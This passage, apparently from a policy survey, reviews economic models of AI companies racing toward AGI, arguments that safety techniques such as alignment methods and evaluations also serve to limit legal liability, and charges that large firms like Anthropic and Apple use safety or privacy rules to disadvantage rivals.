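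In a hypothetical example, ten equally matched companies are racing to build AGI, and the winner gets a prize worth 100. AGI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which case each company would lose 100. A company that stays in the race has a one-in-ten chance of the prize if there is no catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 0.7 × 0.1 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = −23. If it leaves and the other nine continue with the same risk, its expected payoff is −30. Each company therefore stays, although all ten would prefer that nobody built AGI.

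A company in this position could sincerely call for regulation while spending billions to develop AI faster. Bueno de Mesquita thinks this may help explain why some AI companies have done both, since a rule that slows every company reduces the pressure on each one. Less admirable motives could also explain this behaviour, so the model can't be used to determine what any particular company wants.

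Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that several policies can help in some circumstances:

- **Fewer companies.** Mergers or limits on entry leave each company with less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.
- **Control of resources.** Extra computing power or money always brings AGI closer, but its effect on safety depends on how many companies there are. With few competitors, each may use some of the extra resources to make its AI safer, so restricting them can backfire. Above the critical number, more resources increase the risk.
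- **Binding promises.** A company that convincingly commits to going slowly can lead its rivals to slow down as well.
- **A cautious public project.** A government-backed developer that puts safety first could build AGI more safely and encourage private companies to take more care.

### Whether more competitors make the race more dangerous

A year earlier, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the effect of the number of players. In its model, each player chooses how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but also more likely to cause a catastrophe that destroys everyone. The least cautious player's choice determines the risk for all.

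A player that is more careful than its rivals lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. All the players therefore end up with the same restrictions, and the player who most wants to win determines how strict those restrictions can be. If a small technical lead nearly guarantees victory, all the players become extremely reckless, even when the prize is tiny compared with the catastrophe.

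In Polborn's model, a single developer would be the safest, but two are usually the most dangerous number. The effect of a small loosening of restrictions on a developer's chance of winning is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers. This is 0.25 for two developers and 0.09 for ten. A developer that loosens its restrictions gets slightly more powerful technology but risks destroying itself. With many rivals, that extra power is less likely to decide who wins, so the gamble is less attractive. The result holds when the prize is small enough compared with the catastrophe.

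These two models have different implications for merger policy. The later one implies that merging ten companies into two should make the race safer, while the earlier one implies that this could make it more dangerous and that only a merger into a single company would reliably help. It is hard to say why the results differ, because the models differ in several ways. For example, caution has no direct cost in the earlier model, but companies in the later one have to pay for it out of a limited budget.

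*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) mostly supports the later model. Each company bears only its own share of a catastrophe, and that share shrinks as more companies join the race, so each has less reason to slow down. This assumes that additional companies don't in themselves add to the total danger. If they do, individual companies may slow down a little, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

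Gan also estimates how much racing could increase the risk of catastrophe. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that is better than human scientists in every field. Three racing companies complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting its speed, would lower the risk only to about 54%.

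These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies choose that speed. The model can't show that companies actually race this hard. It does suggest that if they did, most of the pressure would come from the wish to be first, because companies that were merely impatient and ignored harm to their rivals would still go much more slowly.

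The model also casts doubt on safety agreements that don't limit speed. In September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits but lets each choose its own pace. Gan argues that such audits can reduce risk but won't slow the race, because each company gains as much as before from going faster. A promise by one company to slow down would also achieve much less than a common rule, because its rivals would match only part of its slowdown.

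### When rivals can hold each other back

In Gan's model, companies choose once how much computing power to devote to research. Real companies can watch each other and respond, which makes restraint easier to sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

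When the danger is low, the companies race. At intermediate levels, they may either race or settle into "pacing", advancing only as fast as safety knowledge allows, and either pattern can last. When the danger is high, only pacing is stable. If one company breaks away, the other races to catch up, so the first gets only a temporary lead in exchange for a greater risk of disaster. Faster progress in safety research and more patient companies both make pacing easier.

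Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company that can hide its most capable models for a while can build a larger lead before its rivals react. A company that wants its rivals to show restraint therefore has some reason to support rules that require every company to disclose what its internal models can do.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It describes a "suicide region" in which companies release AI as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so, and argues that even the threat of extinction would not deter them. The conclusions differ partly because the companies in this model are racing for a decisive advantage, whereas those in Fudenberg and Koh's model can usually catch up with a leader.

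The pessimistic paper argues that liability could still help, even though nobody could collect damages after an extinction. It argues that the same failure to make AI behave as intended could cause either a survivable accident or extinction, and a company can't know in advance which it will be. A company that fears paying damages for a survivable accident could therefore end up preventing both.

### Where these models disagree with the optimists

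In Tsoy's model of travel agencies, as in these race models, companies care only about profit, yet competition leads them to buy more safety. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about who pays for accidents, what a company gains by being early, and what customers know.

In Tsoy's model, agencies suffer from their own chatbots' mistakes, so preventing those mistakes saves them money, whereas in the race models much of the harm falls on rivals or the public. Either assumption can be realistic, depending on the accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should produce considerable investment in preventing many types of accident, partly because safer products are often better products. It also argues that frontier developers neglect research into rare catastrophes.

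Tsoy's model also includes no benefit from being early, because all the agencies enter the market together. It is uncertain how much real AI companies gain from being early. Choi and colleagues mention several possible advantages: early users provide data that improves the product, customers find it hard to switch once an AI system has adapted to their habits, and a company with a better model can use it to develop the next one.

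The first two advantages look fairly weak for some customers, because many businesses already pay both Anthropic and OpenAI and could probably switch easily. The third could be much stronger, and it doesn't depend on keeping customers. Competition might therefore lead companies to take care in selling today's products but rush to develop more powerful models.

The optimists' argument also depends on customers being able to recognise a safer product. Buyers can notice a chatbot that invents refunds and switch to a competitor, but they can't easily tell that a company skipped a test for a rare, disastrous fault. In Choi and colleagues' model, nobody outside the company sees its test results, so the only convincing evidence of safety is a period on the market without an accident.

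Customers' concern for safety can give companies a reason to release early. Choi and colleagues point out that the first company to release may have a larger market share partly because customers prefer a product that has already proved safe. If that preference is strong, a company that waits and tests carefully will lose customers to one that took a gamble and was lucky. Independent tests that customers trusted could reduce the problem, because a careful company could then prove its product was safe before releasing it.

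## The view that protective techniques are also chosen to limit the reach of law

A company can reduce the burden the law places on it, sometimes with the same technique that protects its users. For example, a messaging service that encrypts conversations so that only the participants can read them gives those people real privacy, and also spares itself the trouble of searching the conversations when the police ask. The optimists and their critics mostly treat the law as fixed. In their models, a company works out what accidents will cost it and then decides how careful to be.

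Some scholars suspect that AI companies choose protective techniques partly for benefits like this. The idea grew out of a study of music piracy.

### How software can lower the cost of law

Wu (2003) argues in *When Code Isn't Law* that a programmer can work like a tax lawyer, looking for gaps between what a law aims to do and what it covers in practice, then designing software to exploit them.

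His simplest example is a driver who would gain $50 from speeding but faces a 20% chance of a $500 fine. The expected fine is $100, so the driver obeys the limit. A $40 radar detector that removes any chance of getting caught would leave the driver $10 ahead by speeding. Drivers could also campaign to repeal the speed limit. If that cost $100,000, no single driver would pay for it, but 100,000 drivers could split the cost at $1 each.

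A radar detector is an avoidance mechanism, a technique that puts an activity outside an existing law or makes that law harder to enforce. A campaign to change a law is a change mechanism, a practice that influences which laws legislators make or how courts and regulators interpret them. For an AI company deciding whether to adopt a safety measure, avoidance mechanisms reduce the fines and damages it expects to pay now, while change mechanisms bring lighter regulation later.

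Wu uses the legal scholar Leo Katz's term "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. For example, a mother who can't deduct a gift to her son from her taxes might arrange a complicated loan that has the same effect.

File-sharing networks exploited a weakness in copyright enforcement. Copyright owners had long relied on suing a few gatekeepers, such as publishers and record manufacturers, because suing millions of people at home was expensive and unpopular. Napster left songs on its users' computers but kept a central index of them, and record companies sued it in 1999. The early version of Gnutella had no central index, so record companies had far fewer targets other than users.

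This also meant that searches could overload the network and that, without a central authority, fake files were hard to keep out. Gnutella's designers accepted these drawbacks to avoid liability, so their motive is unusually easy to see.

Wu expected such software to matter most to large, disorganised groups like music fans, who can't easily pool their money for lobbying. AI companies are few, rich and well organised, so his theory suggests that they should mostly lobby. They still have a reason to avoid laws as well, because a company keeps the benefit of avoiding a law for itself but shares the benefit of changing one with its rivals.

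### Six techniques with a legal use

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, apply this theory to AI. Wu treated software only as a way to avoid the law, but Yew and Judge argue that technical practices can also help change it. They discuss three techniques of each type.

| Technique | Type | Public justification | Possible legal function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Avoidance | Privacy, security and national control over data | Supports the claim that scrambled records are not personal data |
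| Decentralised training | Avoidance | Privacy, shared benefits and less concentrated power | Supports the claim that the company never collects the data; makes copyrighted sources harder to trace |
| Synthetic data | Avoidance | Less bias, more privacy and more varied data | Supports the claim that the company needs no consent and owes no attribution |
| Open-source release | Change | Innovation and shared research | Helps companies obtain exemptions from new laws |
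| Evaluations | Change | Scientific rigour in a field that is still young | Favour voluntary commitments and make companies the technical authorities |
| Alignment techniques | Change | Safety without constant human supervision | Hide human labour and blur who is liable |

The avoidance cases depend on legal arguments that a court might reject, so a technique can fail to limit the law's reach and still protect people, or the reverse.

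### Automated alignment and the missing human

Alignment techniques train a model to behave as people intend. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Newer methods give much of this work to AI. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, people write principles, and a model uses them to criticise and compare answers. OpenAI's rule-based rewards also score answers without people having to keep judging new ones.

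Yew and Judge accept that automation makes this work more efficient, but they object when companies present it as a system that runs without people, because AI still depends on a large workforce that labels data and tests models. If regulators come to think that the software handles safety by itself, they may overlook those workers.

They may also see less need for human oversight. Documents from the European Parliament's Archive Unit state that Constitutional AI "ensures" that a model follows its rules, and describe the system in terms of "compliance". But training a model on principles only makes it more likely to follow them, and a model that follows a company's principles perfectly could still break the law.

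The last part of the argument concerns liability. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of medicine. If a human reviewer had approved similar answers, the patient's lawyer could question the reviewer and the manager who wrote the reviewer's instructions. If instead one model trained the chatbot and another tested it, the lawyer may struggle to find the decision that went wrong. Yew and Judge borrow the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's phrase "vacuums of accountability" for this problem.

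This seems to be the weakest of the six cases. Yew and Judge give no example of a developer that escaped liability in this way. The judgments of thousands of contractors may be as hard to trace as a model's, and a court can at least read a written constitution. The effect would also depend on the type of claim. Someone suing for negligence has to show that the company was careless, so the lack of an identifiable decision-maker could matter. Under the EU's product liability rules, the claimant has to prove a defect and the damage it caused, but not whose fault it was.

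The European Parliament example is better evidence, although it shows only that officials repeated a flattering description. Nobody has shown that they weakened a law because of it.

### Framing, pretext and washing

Critics often accuse companies of "privacy washing" or "ethics washing", which means promoting a practice as good when its real effects are bad. A pretext is a respectable reason that hides the real one. Framing is subtler, because a company can frame a practice by emphasising some true facts and leaving out others.

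The encrypted messaging service is framing its decision if it talks about privacy but never mentions what it saves on police requests. It is using privacy as a pretext if it wanted only the savings, and it is privacy washing if it can secretly read the messages. An engineer could expose the washing by examining the product, but proving a pretext requires evidence of what the company's managers were thinking.

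Yew and Judge mostly criticize how companies frame these techniques. They say they don't claim the techniques are necessarily ineffective, and they treat whether the privacy techniques protect people as a separate question. But phrases such as "ulterior function" and "attempts to bypass" imply a motive that their examples often don't establish.

Their argument builds on Rodrigo Ochigame's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"*, published in The Intercept in 2019. Ochigame, who had spent 14 months in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, argues that governments can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that hardly affect profits, or restrict or ban its use. In Ochigame's view, technology companies promoted "ethical AI" because it made the first two options look sufficient. When San Francisco and three other cities banned facial recognition in 2019, Microsoft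 was lobbying for less restrictive laws that would require tests for bias.

Ochigame's main evidence comes from the Partnership on AI, a group that five technology companies founded in 2016. In 2018 it prepared a statement for California officials on software that predicts which defendants are too risky to release before trial. Ochigame and several colleagues opposed any use of such software, but the draft focused on how to use it responsibly. Joichi Ito, the lab's director, complained in an email that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say". In a later meeting, he and Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair, discussed how promoting AI ethics had become "whitewashing", though both said their original intentions had been better.

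The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made a similar accusation in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019).

Ochigame was not neutral, having urged Ito to leave the Partnership, but the emails are stronger evidence than most such accusations have. They show that insiders thought the group was weakening criticism, but not that the companies founded it for that purpose. None of the major companies in the Partnership sold the pretrial software, so they had little direct financial reason to defend it, though they did have a large market for facial recognition.

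People can also support the same work for different reasons. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork told Ochigame that she had long worried about discriminatory advertising when she began researching fair algorithms at Microsoft. Her managers encouraged the work because the company was developing a new advertising system and would gain from a service "free of regulatory problems". Ochigame believes Dwork's own intentions were honest.

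### What would show a legal motive

A legal benefit is weak evidence of a legal motive because many protective techniques bring legal benefits. Suppose 100 companies adopt a technique, 50 of them mainly for legal reasons, and it reduces liability for all 50 of those and 40 of the others. Learning that the technique reduced a company's liability then raises the probability that the company adopted it mainly for legal reasons only from 50% to about 56%.

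An internal message that names legal protection as the main reason for choosing a technique would be much stronger evidence. If such messages existed at 30 of the legally motivated companies and 3 of the others, finding one would raise the probability of a legal motive to 91%.

The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 2005, when it had to decide whether the file-sharing companies Grokster and StreamCast intended their users to infringe copyright. According to the Congressional Research Service, proof of that purpose had to come from evidence beyond the product's design and distribution. In the opinion, as published by FindLaw, the court relied partly on the companies' efforts to attract former Napster users and their failure to develop filters. StreamCast's chief technology officer had said that its "goal is to get in trouble with the law and get sued", as quoted in Mondaq's *Grokster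 The Supreme Court Finally Speaks on Indirect Copyright Infringement*. But Goldman, in *Grokster Supreme Court Ruling*, cites a footnote in which the court said a lack of filters would not be enough on its own.

#### Internal documents

Several authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated books, and the company had to reveal internal discussions. Employees called using LibGen, a library of such books, a "medium-high legal risk" and discussed "mitigations", according to text in the AI Incident Database. One manager suggested training Llama to refuse requests for the first three pages of a Harry Potter novel.

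That refusal would help the novelist as well as Meta. All Global News' *Meta AI Training* reports that the team also set models to refuse to tell users which e-books had been used to train them. Withholding that information would help only Meta, because it doesn't stop anyone from copying a book but makes it harder for authors to find out that Meta used theirs.

Other documents suggest mixed motives. Digiday's *AI Briefing Copyright battles bring Meta and OpenAI datasets under the microscope* reports that Meta's teams knew they might face fines under the EU's AI Act if their use of LibGen came to light. The teams also suggested checking training data for information about biological weapons and for harmful stereotypes, which would have done little to defend Meta against the authors.

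Such documents need careful reading because the opposing lawyers choose which ones to highlight. For example, Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Approved AI Training on Pirated Books, Filings Say* (2025) reports that a Meta employee admitted removing copyright information to "conceal widespread copyright infringement", but the quoted words come from filings by the authors suing Meta. A lack of incriminating messages doesn't prove much either, since careful employees may never write them.

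#### Timing

A company that adopts a technique soon after a legal threat may also reveal a legal motive. Ochigame lists several ethical principles and fairness tools that companies announced in 2018, when scandals over personal data and facial recognition were leading to calls for regulation. Facebook announced its fairness tool in May, two months after the public learned that a political marketing firm had obtained data on more than 50 million of its users. Microsoft, however, published its principles in January, before any of the scandals Ochigame lists.

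Even close timing can mislead about a company's motive, because a scandal alarms customers and employees as well as legislators, and the company may be responding to any of them. Stronger evidence of a legal motive would be a company using a technique only in countries where the law rewarded it, or abandoning it once the reward disappeared.

#### Choosing the better shield

A company's motive is clearest when it could have protected people better at a similar cost but chose the technique with the greater legal benefit. Costs are rarely similar, so this comparison is hard to make. The Atlantic (2025) reports that a Meta director warned colleagues that licensing even one book would undermine the company's strategy of arguing that training on books without permission was fair use. This shows that legal strategy affected Meta's choice of data. But a research scientist had also called one possible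 deal "unreasonably expensive", so Meta might have avoided licences anyway.

Meta could also have tried harder to stop Llama from memorising books, instead of only training it to refuse requests for them. Llama 3.1 70B could recall 42% of the first Harry Potter book, while a model of similar size from the previous year had memorised only 4.4%, according to Slashdot's *Meta's Llama 3.1 Can Recall 42% of the First Harry Potter Book*. Meta apparently did little to prevent this, perhaps because it preferred the cheaper refusal training or did not know how to reduce memorisation without making the model worse.

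#### Influence on regulators

With change mechanisms, it is also hard to tell whether a company's efforts worked. If companies were steering regulators by overwhelming them with technical material, some of that material should appear in their comments on proposed rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in 2,664 comments on 40 American federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources.

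Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone probably don't give companies control over regulators' information. They also repeat the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match a group's wishes even if the group hasn't captured the regulator. Their study can't rule out influence through private meetings or funded research, and counting citations doesn't show which comments persuaded anyone.

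### Whether protective techniques should reduce liability

One reply to this suspicion is that good law should reduce the liability of companies that use protective techniques. These techniques still protect people when a company adopts them only to avoid a lawsuit, and fewer companies would pay for them if they brought no legal advantage.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act already gives online services in the United States a safe harbour, which protects them from some copyright liability if they take certain steps against infringement, such as adopting a policy for dealing with repeat offenders. Its value depends on how much liability a company would face without it. In March 2026 the Supreme Court decided that an internet provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it, according to Stanford Copyright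 and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Failing to qualify for the safe harbour does not in itself make a provider liable, according to Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

Suppose a provider spends $2 million a year meeting the safe harbour's conditions. If it would otherwise expect to pay $10 million in damages, it gains $8 million by meeting them. If a court decision reduces the expected damages to $1 million, it loses $1 million by meeting them. In *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* (2026), Perkins Coie still expects most providers to keep following the safe harbour's requirements as an extra layer of protection.

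The law can also reward results instead of particular techniques. In a case that authors brought against Meta, the judge found that Llama could not act as a direct substitute for their books because it didn't reproduce a meaningful amount of them, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). This finding helped Meta's fair use defence, and it gives other developers a reason to prevent copying by whatever method works best.

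A law that rewards a technique regardless of its results can encourage companies to choose a less effective one. Suppose a company expects to cause $10 million of harm and to pay for all of it. Techniques A and B cost the same, but A would prevent 80% of the harm and B only 20%. If the law exempts anyone who uses B from liability, the company saves $10 million with B but only $8 million with A, so it chooses B and leaves other people to bear $8 million of harm. If the law instead reduces liability in proportion to the harm prevented, B saves the company only $2 million, so it chooses A.

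Under the proportional rule, even a company that cared only about its legal bills would choose the better technique. But someone has to measure how much harm each technique prevents. Yew and Judge therefore want regulators to examine companies' business incentives and to keep enough technical expertise to check whether the promised protection is real.

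## The view that large companies use safety rules to keep out rivals

AI companies that want less regulation for themselves may still support rules that would burden their competitors more. If a law required every developer to pay for an outside safety audit, a company with billions in revenue could easily afford this, but a start-up might have to close, and its customers would need another supplier. Critics suspect that some large AI companies support safety rules for this reason. They call this regulatory capture, in which a law or agency meant to serve the public instead serves an industry or its strongest companies.

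### How a company can profit from a costly rule

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its competitors go bankrupt. Predatory pricing loses money at once and may never pay off. Raising rivals' costs can pay off immediately, even if every rival survives, because companies with higher costs sell less and the others can then charge more. It can also cost the dominant company almost nothing, for example if a compulsory product standard excludes its rivals.

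Their model has one dominant company and many small ones. If a rule makes each extra unit more expensive for the small companies to supply, they supply less and the market price rises. The dominant company profits if the price rises by more than its own cost per unit. For small changes, and with the dominant company's output held constant, their model implies

**price rise = increase in rivals' cost per extra unit / (1 + d / (r × s))**

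Here d is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, r is the percentage by which the small companies increase their output in response to the same rise, and s is the small companies' share of the market. Suppose d is 0.5, r is 2 and s is 40%. A rule that costs the small companies $10 per unit then raises the price by about $6.15, so the dominant company gains if the rule costs it less than about $6.15 per unit. If customers could easily do without the product, so that d were 4, the price would rise by only about $1.67.

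Many safety rules impose largely fixed costs. Testing a model for dangerous skills, for example, costs about the same whether the model has a thousand users or a million. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on costs that vary with output. A fixed cost gives a surviving rival no reason to sell less, so a large company usually benefits only if the cost drives a rival out of business or deters a new one from entering the market.

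The table shows a hypothetical rule that costs each of two companies $5 million a year. If the small company closes, half its sales move to the large one, which keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue before the rule | 10,000 | 40 |
| Profit before the rule | 2,000 | 4 |
| Cost of the rule as a share of revenue | 0.05% | 12.5% |
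| Profit if both stay open | 1,995 | −1 |
| Profit if the small company closes | 2,007 | 0 |

The small company closes, and the large one ends up $7 million better off. If the small company had started with a profit of $6 million instead of $4 million, it would have stayed open and the rule would have cost the large company $5 million. A large company therefore can't count on gaining from a rule unless it knows its rivals are close to failing.

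Salop and Scheffman suggest judging such conduct by whether it profits the dominant company, harms competitors and leaves consumers worse off. A safety rule's effect on the public also depends on the accidents it prevents. If the small company's product would have caused $100 million of harm a year, the public is better off without it, regardless of why the large company supported the rule.

### The charge against Anthropic

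In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving that post (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). In his view, Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open-source models.

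Sacks expects an AI agency similar to the DMV, the American office that licenses drivers, to create long queues for testing and approval, and to hold back American companies while Chinese ones carry on. A queue would hurt some companies much more than others. A start-up with $30 million in the bank that spends $2.5 million a month would use up a quarter of its money in a three-month wait, while a company with older models on sale would keep earning.

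Supporters of open-weight models also worry that a law requiring every developer to monitor its users and withdraw dangerous models would cost closed developers some money but make open release impossible. They see wide access as a safeguard because it stops a few companies from controlling the technology. Sacks wrote that Dario Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", whereas he and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize".

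Sacks has interests of his own. Gizmodo describes him as a venture capitalist who made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, and such investors often gain when start-ups face fewer rules. Companies can also capture a government by persuading it not to regulate. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes how governments use AI rules to compete with each other and how companies act strategically within that competition. A company that wants no rules can use warnings about losing to China, much as one that wants strict rules can use warnings about catastrophe.

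### Exemptions for small developers

Anthropic mainly answers that the rules it supports exempt small companies. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) points out that California's frontier AI law was written to exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and says Anthropic proposed an early version of this exemption. He adds that tens of thousands of start-ups work with Anthropic, so harming them would make no sense. He told KQED that the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" doing so.

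According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, and excluded models trained with less than a set amount of computing power. An exemption like this reverses the result in the table: the small company keeps its $4 million profit, while the large one loses $5 million and gains nothing.

The Decoder reported that Anthropic was the only major AI company to back the California bill openly. More large developers would probably have supported the bill if it had given them all an advantage over start-ups. It could still have suited Anthropic in particular, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published safety frameworks by then, so having to publish one would have been little burden for them too.

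Exemptions protect the smallest companies better than the ones most likely to challenge a leader. A developer that has just passed $500 million in revenue could probably afford a rule that cost $5 million, or 1% of its revenue, but a security standard that cost $200 million would take 40%. Sacks also complained about the states in general, and a company that California exempts might not be exempt elsewhere. Amodei says he would prefer a single national standard, which would reduce that problem.

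Kahn accepts that large companies find it easier to comply with regulation, but notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. Amodei thinks the cost of computing power naturally concentrates the AI industry. Because the industry has only a few serious competitors, losing one would reduce competition more than the closure of one restaurant would.

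### How safety expectations can help newcomers

Safety expectations can also work against established companies. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an established company and a newcomer that each divide their training data between examples that teach the model to be as useful as possible and examples that teach it to be as safe as possible. These goals can conflict, for instance when a user asks for dangerous information.

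The established company has to meet a stricter safety limit than the newcomer because it has more users who might discover faults and damage its reputation, and because some laws apply only to the largest developers. The newcomer can therefore devote more of its data to performance. Jagadeesan and colleagues calculate how much data the newcomer needs to perform as well as the established company.

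If neither company had to consider safety, a newcomer with limited data could never match a rival with unlimited data. But safety training causes a loss of performance that extra data can't remove. In the model, this loss is proportional to the square of the share of data spent on safety. If that share rises from 10% to 20%, the loss quadruples, and the newcomer needs only about a fifty-ninth as much data to catch up as it did at 10%, based on a scaling rate estimated from real language models.

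The results are less extreme when the established company's data is also limited. If the established company has little data, the newcomer needs about the same amount. In an intermediate range, if the established company increases its data 16-fold, the newcomer has to increase its own only about 8-fold. Beyond that range, the amount the newcomer needs hardly rises.

This advantage depends on the newcomer facing a weaker safety limit. As the two limits converge, the gap between the two companies' best possible performance shrinks. Halving that gap multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about 8 at first and by about 15 later. Under identical limits, no finite amount of data would let the newcomer match a rival with unlimited data. The model therefore supports both exemptions for small developers and Sacks's fear of strict rules that apply to everyone.

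However, the newcomer succeeds partly by being less safe, which Jagadeesan and colleagues warn can lead to a "race to the bottom for safety". An exemption may bring in the kind of careless developer that worried Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who wanted minimum practices for all.

The result also depends on safety training making models less useful, because the newcomer would otherwise have no advantage. In Tsoy's model of travel agencies, additional safety data never reduces usefulness. Jagadeesan and colleagues also assume that every user picks the model that performs best, but some business customers may demand more evidence of safety from an unfamiliar company than from a famous one.

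The two theories conflict mainly because they are about different burdens, though a single law could impose both. A fixed-price audit is harder on a small company, while public scrutiny that makes a model more cautious is harder on a large one.

### Who pays when one company holds several positions

Vertical integration, in which one company operates at several stages of a supply chain, can change who pays for a safety measure, even when the law applies equally to every developer.

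Suppose a developer has to spend $100 million on additional tests, including $60 million on computing power. Its cloud provider owns 10% of the developer and keeps 30% of its computing sales as profit. The provider gains $18 million from the extra sales and loses about $10 million as a shareholder, for a net gain of about $8 million. If the provider also trains its own models, as Google does, it can run the same tests for $82 million because it pays no profit margin on the computing. A rule requiring these tests would therefore cost the provider less than it would cost the developers who are its customers.

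Large companies may also influence which tests become standard. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) warns that cooperation on safety could hide an anticompetitive alliance, and proposes that government supervise how companies write the standards. Brookings discloses that its donors include Microsoft and IBM.

Developers that sell applications may compete with their own customers. In *Cost-Raising Strategies*, Salop and Scheffman (1987) describe a "vertical price squeeze," in which a company charges its competitors more for something they need, giving up some profit on those sales to earn more on the finished product. They add that such strategies can work without driving anyone out of business.

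A safety condition could have the same effect as a higher price. Suppose a developer requires independent coding tools to pass an expensive security review before they can use its model, but doesn't review its own tool. It earns $4 from each user of an independent tool and $9 from each user of its own. If the review forces an independent tool to close, the developer gains $5 for every user who switches to its own tool and loses $4 for every user who leaves altogether. It profits if more than about 44% of the closed tool's users switch.

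Because Anthropic sells coding tools as well as access to its models, this possibility weakens Amodei's argument that the company has no reason to harm start-ups, though it doesn't show that Anthropic has tried to harm them. Integration can also make products safer. Tsoy's provider may do too little safety training because its customers receive part of the benefit, whereas a developer that runs its own application keeps all of the benefit from safety training in that application.

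Open-weight models shift much of the cost of safety to whoever runs them. A business that hosts one has to add its own filters and monitoring, and if it doesn't, the public bears the resulting harm. Closed developers have to compete with these much cheaper models, so a rule that removed open models from the market could be very profitable for them. It might also prevent serious harm if one of those models turned out to be dangerous. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their particular risks.

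### Apple's App Tracking Transparency

Competition authorities have examined App Tracking Transparency, a privacy rule that Apple imposed on other companies in April 2021. It requires iPhone and iPad apps to ask permission before tracking a person across other companies' apps and websites. An app that doesn't get permission can't use the identifier that lets advertisers recognise the device.

Apple also sells advertising, but it uses data from its own services, so it doesn't have to show this prompt for its ads. Large companies such as Meta and Google also have plenty of their own data. Small publishers often depend on data from others to sell the ads that fund their apps.

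France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 for abusing its dominant position. According to its *Targeted advertising*, the authority accepted the aim of protecting privacy but found that the way Apple asked users for permission to track them was neither necessary nor proportionate. Permission given through Apple's prompt did not satisfy French data protection law, so publishers had to ask again with their own prompt. Users who wanted to allow tracking therefore had to consent twice, although a single refusal was enough to block it. Until a later software update, Apple did not ask users of its own apps for consent.

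France's data protection regulator told the competition authority that small changes would let one prompt serve both purposes without reducing users' protection. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) similarly found that Apple could have provided the same privacy in a single step, and fined it €98.6 million in December 2025. Apple said it would appeal the Italian decision, according to TechCentral.ie. Its French appeal was still undecided in April 2026, according to *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*.

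Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, took the preliminary view in 2025 that Apple might be unlawfully favouring itself. It closed the case in August 2026 without fining Apple or finding that it had broken the law. Apple rejected the authority's assessment but agreed to redesign the prompt. PPC Land (2026) reports that Apple will remove a warning hand symbol and the word "tracking", and let publishers combine the two requests. The commitments last seven years and formally cover only Germany, but the changes will apply in almost all EU countries, according to Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says*.

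Apple faces a £2 billion claim in the United Kingdom on behalf of thousands of developers, according to Law360's *Apple Hit With £2B UK Claim Over App Tracking Rules*. Holt (2026) reports in *Apple has been sued for $2.7 billion over App Tracking Transparency rules* that the lawsuit alleges Apple's app tracking policy was stricter on other developers than on Apple itself.

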